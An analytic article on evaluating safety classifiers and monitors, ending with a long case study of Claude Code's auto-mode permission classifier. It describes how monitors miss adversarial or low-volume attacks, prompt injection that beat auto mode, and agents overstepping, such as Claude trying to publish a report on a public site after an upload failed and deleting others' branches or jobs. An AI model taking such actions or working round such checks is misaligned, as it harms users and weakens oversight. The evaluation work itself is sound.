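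He then tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, including paraphrased harmful prompts and public jailbreaks. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Every run produced an alarm, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as successes, because in the others the monitor had raised an alarm before the shift or on a matching stream with no shift. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift. Paraphrases took longest to detect with ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, at 86 prompts, compared with 28 for DeBERTa, a smaller classifier. For prompts with computer-generated suffixes, detection was slower with DeBERTa, so one classifier's results don't predict another's.

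These results show that the monitor detects a sudden flood of harmful prompts, but not that it detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy. Leong also streamed 22 prompts altered to make DeBERTa score them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because successful attacks produce the same low scores as harmless traffic.

Monitors can also miss small attacks. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected shifted prompts 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at only 4%, but its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was 100% in one test run and 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results. At the invented service, 10,000 harmful requests sent by an attacker over a day would make up only 1% of traffic.

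False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt control streams, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with a million requests a day, equivalent to 2,000 such streams, would have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. More varied harmless traffic, including code, creative writing and long conversations, raised one classifier's rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative sample lowered that rate to 2.6%, so an operator should calibrate on its own traffic and over a period as long as the one it plans to monitor.

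### Conformal calibration

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust how cautiously it treats uncertain scores. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. The set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on that label. Otherwise, the system abstains, for example by sending the item to a person.

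Suppose an operator has nine labeled requests and wants the set to contain the true label at least 80% of the time. For each request, it calculates an error, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The nine errors, in order, are

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80

Nine plus one for the new request is ten, and 80% of ten is eight, so the rule uses the eighth error, 0.55, as the cutoff. A label goes into the set if its error would be at most the cutoff.

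| Probability that the new request is harmful | Error if harmful | Error if harmless | Labels in the set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Harmful | Block |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | Send to a person |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Harmless | Let through |

The 80% holds on average if new requests come from the same source as the nine. When traffic shifts, the operator can give more weight to the old requests that most resemble the new ones. If the request with the error of 0.80 counts five times, the total weight is 14 instead of 10, and 80% of that is 11.2. The first eight errors have a combined weight of only 8, so the cutoff moves to 0.80. The request with a probability of 0.3 now has both labels and goes to a person.

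Leong's system finds the weights by training a simple model to tell old traffic from new, using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without an error message. The representations had so many dimensions that the model could separate old from new perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, and the weights didn't show which prompts resembled the new traffic. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one shift where Leong tested it. Coverage, the share of sets containing the true label, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Meta's Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%.

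Even the improved figures are hard to use because Leong didn't measure how often his system abstained. A system that put both labels in every set would have 100% coverage and decide nothing. His calibration prompts were also all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, so the drop in coverage partly reflects that change. An operator should treat an alarm as a reason to label new traffic, and shouldn't let this method change an enforcing classifier's behavior without those labels.

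### Regime-conditional verification

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a method that collects labels after an alarm. It adds two small probes to an existing classifier. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The researchers call each verdict a regime. Separate probes help because a wrong "safe" verdict is always a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false alarm. If a probe puts the chance of error above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

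The tests covered three classifiers on two datasets, with labels from a language model that applied a written policy. Agreement with that policy improved in all six combinations, and the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had missed. In three combinations, the probes also increased false blocks. On one dataset, the share of harmless items blocked by the Beaver classifier rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Agreement with the datasets' human labels fell in two combinations, in one of them from 98.7% to 95.7%.

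For monitoring, the system counts how often the probes suspect an error and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level. The audit then has four steps:

1. People or a language model label 300 recent items, and the system retrains the probes on them.
2. The new probes take a test on another 300 labeled items.
3. They pass if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the shift, and the false-positive rate no more than 5 points above.
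4. If they fail, the system adds 300 more training labels and tries again, up to four attempts in all. After that, someone has to retrain the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 shifts by adding a new category of harm to traffic screened by Llama Guard. The audits repaired 79 of them, 64 at the first attempt, using a median of 600 labels. Four attempts failed to repair the other 21, at which point the method calls for retraining the classifier.

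"Repaired" means only that the probes passed the test. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The test is also coarse. One set of 300 items contained 47 harmful ones, so each miss lowered recall by about 2 points, and a difference of three misses could decide the result.

The researchers tried retraining, the last resort, once, on a case that had failed 13 audits. It raised the classifier's recall by about 6 points, but in four of five runs it also pushed false blocks over the limit until the researchers refitted the probes. The original classifier passed a larger test of 2,820 items, so the small-test result that led to retraining was probably due to chance. An operator should confirm a failed audit on a larger sample before retraining a classifier, because retraining invalidates the earlier evidence.

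In a separate test, the monitor detected all 100 simulated attacks, when they made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams of 19,000 items. At a million requests a day, that rate would produce about eight false alarms daily and nearly 5,000 labels to collect. Monitoring a random 2% of traffic would cut the false alarms to about one a week, but a real attack would take longer to detect.

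The most worrying failure occurred when Sandoval and Topcu ran several attacks in sequence. After each repair, the system treated the latest attack as part of normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% and 54% of the traffic treated as normal. Audits only followed alarms, so nobody could tell whether the last attack in those two sequences had done any harm. Operators should therefore label a random sample on a fixed schedule, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

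The method needs access to the classifier's internal state, which most customers of a cloud service don't have. Like Leong, its authors tested only shifts they built themselves.

### Advisory use or a narrower scope

The reversal triggers from the rollout catch sudden failures. Reviews and audits find failures that develop more slowly, and the right response depends on how much of the classifier is affected.

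| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Precision is below the break-even at every score | Return to advisory use |
| Precision is below the break-even only at lower scores | Raise the threshold and log the rest |
| One category or group of users gets most of the false blocks | Advisory use for that category or group |
| An untested change has reached production | Restore the old version, or return to advisory use if that is impossible |
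| Reviewers can now catch nearly all the harm in time | Return to advisory use |

The invented service shows why the second response is often better than the first. Of its daily blocks, 67 have scores above 0.9, and about 60 of those are correct, a precision of 90%. Another 169 have lower scores, and 36 of those are correct, a precision of 21%. If a harmful request does 2,000 in harm and a false block does 50, blocking breaks even at a precision of 2.4%, so both groups should stay blocked. If the operator learns that a harmful request does only 100 in harm after review, the break-even precision rises to 33%. The classifier should then return to advisory use for the lower scores but keep blocking requests that score above 0.9.

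Returning to advisory use also reveals the outcomes that blocking had hidden, so the operator can measure the classifier again. Someone has to read the flags, so if the reviewers moved to other work when enforcement began, the operator needs them back before it turns enforcement off.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta narrowed its automated enforcement in January 2025. It would still use automated systems to look for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* recounts. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules at the same time, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

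In December 2024, Meta removed millions of posts a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of those removals were mistakes, not counting its work against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the changes the company then made in the United States to reduce these mistakes. It turned off the systems that made too many mistakes while it improved them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review. Meta didn't mention whether the systems it turned off kept logging verdicts. A shadow log would have shown which posts they would have removed and how many of those posts users reported anyway.

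The table shows the published results for mistakes and for violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category with the clearest change. Prevalence is an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules.

| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence of violent content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
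| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% | Increased | The changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Global precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and review methods for labelers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Similar, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
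| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

The number of mistakes can halve because Meta removes fewer posts, even if its systems are no more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If the same share of removals had been wrong in both periods, mistakes in that category would have fallen by 54%. Precision figures are better evidence of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global ones, which suggest a modest improvement on the 80% to 90% implied for December 2024, if the two estimates measured the same thing.

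The measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled. Some of the rise was real, but an unknown part came from labeling changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the later fall to adjustments in its automated detection. Most other categories changed little. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), still imply that about one in eleven removals on Facebook is wrong.

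Supporters see the change as an overdue correction. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argued that automated flagging always produces false positives and needs human review. The digital-rights group EFF called the enforcement changes positive in theory but condemned the new hate-speech rules. Critics doubted that user reports could replace automated detection. SMEX, a digital-rights organization, pointed out that reports depend on individual judgment and are generally less reliable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Enforcement in those two areas shrank but didn't stop, and removals of bullying posts fell by about a third.

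The cost rule supports part of what Meta did. If 80% of removals are right, giving up automatic removal lowers the expected loss only when the harm left after user reports is less than about a quarter of the harm of a wrongful removal. At 90%, the limit is about a ninth. That could be true of mild insults, but it is hard to believe of graphic violence or serious harassment. Turning off the least accurate systems and raising thresholds is much easier to defend, because an average of 80% to 90% can include systems that are wrong most of the time. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm, but its headline figures are averages for each app, so outsiders can't check whether it cut back in the right places.

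## A case in full: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code runs shell commands and edits files on its user's computer. In its original manual mode, it asks the user to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, a classifier approves or blocks them instead.

In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier replaced a person who could have stopped any action, so the more serious error is letting a dangerous command through. By contrast, an operator who adds a blocking filter to a chatbot worries mostly about false blocks, because every request went through before.

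### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches run without a check because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, since the user can review and undo them with version control. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Users can pre-approve narrow commands, but auto mode suspends broad permissions such as "run any Python program" because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

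The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to err toward blocking. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same text and reasons step by step before it makes the final decision on whether to block the action.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and Claude writes a command that deletes branches from the team's shared server. The classifier's first stage flags the deletion. Its second stage should block the command because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude then receives a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

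The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It removes the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Without the results, however, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the ID.

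The classifier doesn't see web pages, files or command outputs, so a separate probe scans them for prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to what Claude reads but doesn't block anything, so it falls into the disputed category between advisory and enforcing use. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, persuade Claude, and then produce a command that the classifier accepts.

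After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally shut down at these limits. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it refused the action but let Claude keep working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying different wordings to get past the classifier, which the original rule would have stopped.

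If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is the safer choice for an agent.

### From opt-in preview to default

The classifier blocked actions from the first day, and there was no public advisory stage. What Anthropic expanded in steps was its reach.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use auto mode | Who started in it by default |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Team plan, as a research preview | Nobody |
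| May 1 | Max, Team and Enterprise plans, and API customers | Nobody |
| May 30 | Also customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, if they opted in | Nobody |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users | Nobody |
| August 14 | All Claude Code users | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late September | All Claude Code users | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on the newest version |
| Late October | Also users of most other Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans in those apps, as announced |

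The first and fourth dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Claude Code Digest* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, records the limits in force on May 1. Emi's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the date of the extension to the cloud platforms. Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirms that the first change of default took effect on August 14.

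On September 23, Enterprise and API customers still started in manual mode. Five days later, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default from version 2.1.283. In November, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that it was the default on every plan. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onward.

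When the default changed in August, users who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch. People who usually launched Claude Code with all checks disabled could still do so. The change therefore mainly affected people who had been approving actions by hand, and the relevant question for them is whether the classifier catches more than they did.

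### The March figures

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in its March description of the system. The last column of the table below gives the 95% interval for the two stages together, assuming the items were independent.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
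| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. These are the most realistic dangerous cases in the tests, but the tests include only 52 of them. The classifier missed nine, or 17%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three.

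The estimate could also be too low because of how Anthropic found the 52 cases. In each one, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The cases therefore leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

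Anthropic didn't publish how often real actions are dangerous. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a million tool calls would include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would block 83 of those and about 4,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 2%. Precision stays between 1.7% and 2.2% across the interval for the miss rate. If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, it would be about 17%.

Without the second stage, the classifier in this example would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous calls but also block 85,000 harmless ones. Compared with using both stages, that is nearly 8,000 more false blocks for each additional dangerous call stopped.

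A precision of 2% would be unacceptable if every block ended the session. In auto mode, a false block usually causes one retry, because Claude gets the refusal and tries something else. Under the cost rule, a classifier with this precision should block if a dangerous action does more than about 48 times as much harm as a false block. If a retry wastes one minute, the harm has to exceed 48 minutes of work, and deleting a colleague's branch could easily destroy more than that. If a false block destroyed three hours of progress, the harm would have to exceed 140 hours of work.

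Retrying after a false block causes little disruption only if Claude can find another acceptable route. Sometimes the blocked command is the task itself, and then the user has to step in. An obstacle can also lead an agent to do something worse. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that attempt, but a workaround after a false block could carry the same kind of risk.

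Customers' reports give little information about precision. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block. This flag rate doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct, though she presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks.

### How the classifier compares with human approval

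In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggested that many approve them reflexively. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of them.

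To test attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Anthropic then compared each tester's decision with the classifier's on the same command.

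| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

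This is the best evidence for the new default. Both sides judged the same commands, so the difference can't come from cautious people choosing one mode and careless people the other. The gap of 75 percentage points is also too large to be due to chance.

In this artificial setting, though, the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly. Real developers would probably have caught more than the testers did, but they would have needed to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier. A careful engineer who reads every command might manage that, but the average user of a tool that shows hundreds of permission prompts a day probably wouldn't.

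The 89% figure also has weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 1,053. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which favors a classifier that typically errs by misjudging consent. Anthropic also designed the comparison, had an interest in the result, and reported no false-positive rate for either side.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded the sessions for harm. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious.

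Self-selection is a much bigger problem here. In those months users had to opt in to auto mode, and many people avoid it for risky work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when a session touches production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. Auto mode sessions probably run longer, though, which biases the comparison in the other direction by giving each session more opportunities to go wrong.

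The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the two modes may be flagged at different rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic published neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions, and it doesn't say whether the grading model could see which mode each session used. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it adds little to the evidence from the tester study.

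### The outside tests

Anthropic wrote that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but only two of its published results, the comparisons above, include manual review. The outside tests measure how well auto mode resists attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

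Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates combine unseen attacks with ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the published changes imply a new miss rate of nearly 8% on that set, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also didn't report whether the stronger classifier raised more false alarms.

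Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic reviewer.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.4%. The limit is closer to 4% if the ten runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike.

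The test also provides very little information about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With every check disabled, the average success rate was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode could not have prevented more than that. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who optimized directly against the newer models might succeed more often.

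Anthropic chose the companies, commissioned the work and published the results. Holding back the test attacks made it harder for Anthropic to tune the system to them, but it still decided which figures to release.

However, the later *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a prompt-injection attack, published on August 26, that worked in most of a handful of runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The reply was that users should rely on operating-system isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic.

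That reply fits Anthropic's original advice better than its later advice. In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its documentation listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None" and described a sandbox as an additional defense.

### A stress test with 81% misses

The least favorable result comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers outside Anthropic. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they tested auto mode in April on 128 requests whose limits were easy to overstep. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

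For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent could touch. Beside those items, they placed similar ones belonging to other people or other tasks. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another language model judged whether each one stayed within the limits. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous actions allowed | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-positive rate |
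|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%, after allowing for the similarity of actions within one session.

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for canceling a job, it sometimes edited the list directly. A command to cancel someone else's job would go to the classifier, but an edit that removed the same job from the list would not. Claude was using the tool that was available, not trying to evade the check.

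One task, removing stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, most of them through file edits. Without that task, the miss rate would still be 64% (37 of 58), so the unchecked edits explain only part of the problem.

As Ji and colleagues emphasize, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They wrote requests that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. Anthropic had found that its classifier usually detects danger but makes mistakes about consent, so a test made up of cases where consent is doubtful should produce many more misses.

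The study casts doubt on some of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic listed vague requests to clean up branches and cancel a job among the cases auto mode would block. On similar tasks, the classifier missed 17 of 22 dangerous branch deletions, and auto mode as a whole missed 17 of 32 dangerous job cancellations.

The study is also limited because it used one model, ran each request once and simulated the systems the agent was maintaining. Some of the false blocks came from repeated attempts at the same command. The share of tasks that Claude completed safely rose from 29.7% to 32.8% with auto mode, but the difference is only four tasks and could be due to chance.

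Anthropic has since added rules that address some of these failures. Newer versions block cluster commands that affect more than the resource the user named. They also block Claude from deleting resources that it didn't create and the user didn't mention. Ji and colleagues tested the April version, so their figures may overstate how much the classifier misses today. But in September the classifier still didn't check ordinary edits inside the project folder, except those to a short list of protected locations.

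### Which gate conditions Anthropic met

The table compares Anthropic's public record with the release gate conditions set out earlier. It covers the August change of default, which affected far more people than the opt-in preview.

| Condition | What Anthropic published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed version | Main error rates from March; the prompt-injection test used version 2.1.205, but the default required 2.1.228 or later | No |
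| Scope | The plans, platforms and actions covered | Yes |
| Limit on false positives | 0.4% in March, with no limit and no later figure | Partly |
| Limit on misses | Several miss rates, with no limit | Partly |
| Shadow run | None | No |
| Red-teaming standard | Two outside tests, with no pass mark | Partly |
| Comparison with current practice | The tester study | Yes, for typical users |
| Conditions for reversal | Block limits for each session, none for the whole service | Partly |
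| Person who decides | Nobody named | No |

The false-positive rate is the most surprising gap because it is the easiest to measure. The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic employees' use of a classifier built on Sonnet 4.6. By September the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 by default and had dozens more rules, many of which could block legitimate work. Outside customers also use systems that the classifier has less information about. A new sample of 10,000 calls would have shown whether the figure still held.

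Anthropic can quickly turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in manual approval mode. Administrators can disable auto mode for an organization, and individual users can switch out of it with a keystroke. Anthropic has not said publicly how many incidents or misses would make it turn auto mode off.

The limits of three and 20 blocks were public from March, but they apply only within a single session. Anthropic published no conditions for changing the default before it reported the results. The standard, at least as safe as an average user, appeared in the same August announcement as the evidence for it. Anthropic may have set internal limits earlier, but outsiders can't check whether it chose the standard before or after seeing the data.

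The decision was still reasonable for people who approve prompts without reading them. If 100 dangerous commands arise and users behave like the testers, about 86 run under manual approval. With the classifier, 11 run at the tester study's miss rate and 17 at the March rate. An attentive reviewer who catches 95 would let only 5 run, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode can't replace careful review of high-stakes changes. The default still applies to those reviewers unless they or their administrators change it.

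There is less evidence to support the October extension. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps, but noted that its published data covered only Claude Code. Evidence about shell commands may not apply to an app that sends messages on someone's behalf. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, one engineering manager had already configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

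Anthropic could have filled several of these gaps with a shadow run of the classifier while users still approved actions by hand. Blind review of the cases where the classifier and the user disagreed, and of a sample of the actions both allowed, would have compared the classifier with real developers working on their own code. Users' choice of mode could not have distorted the result. The test would have required computing power and permission to use the data but would not have exposed users to additional risk.
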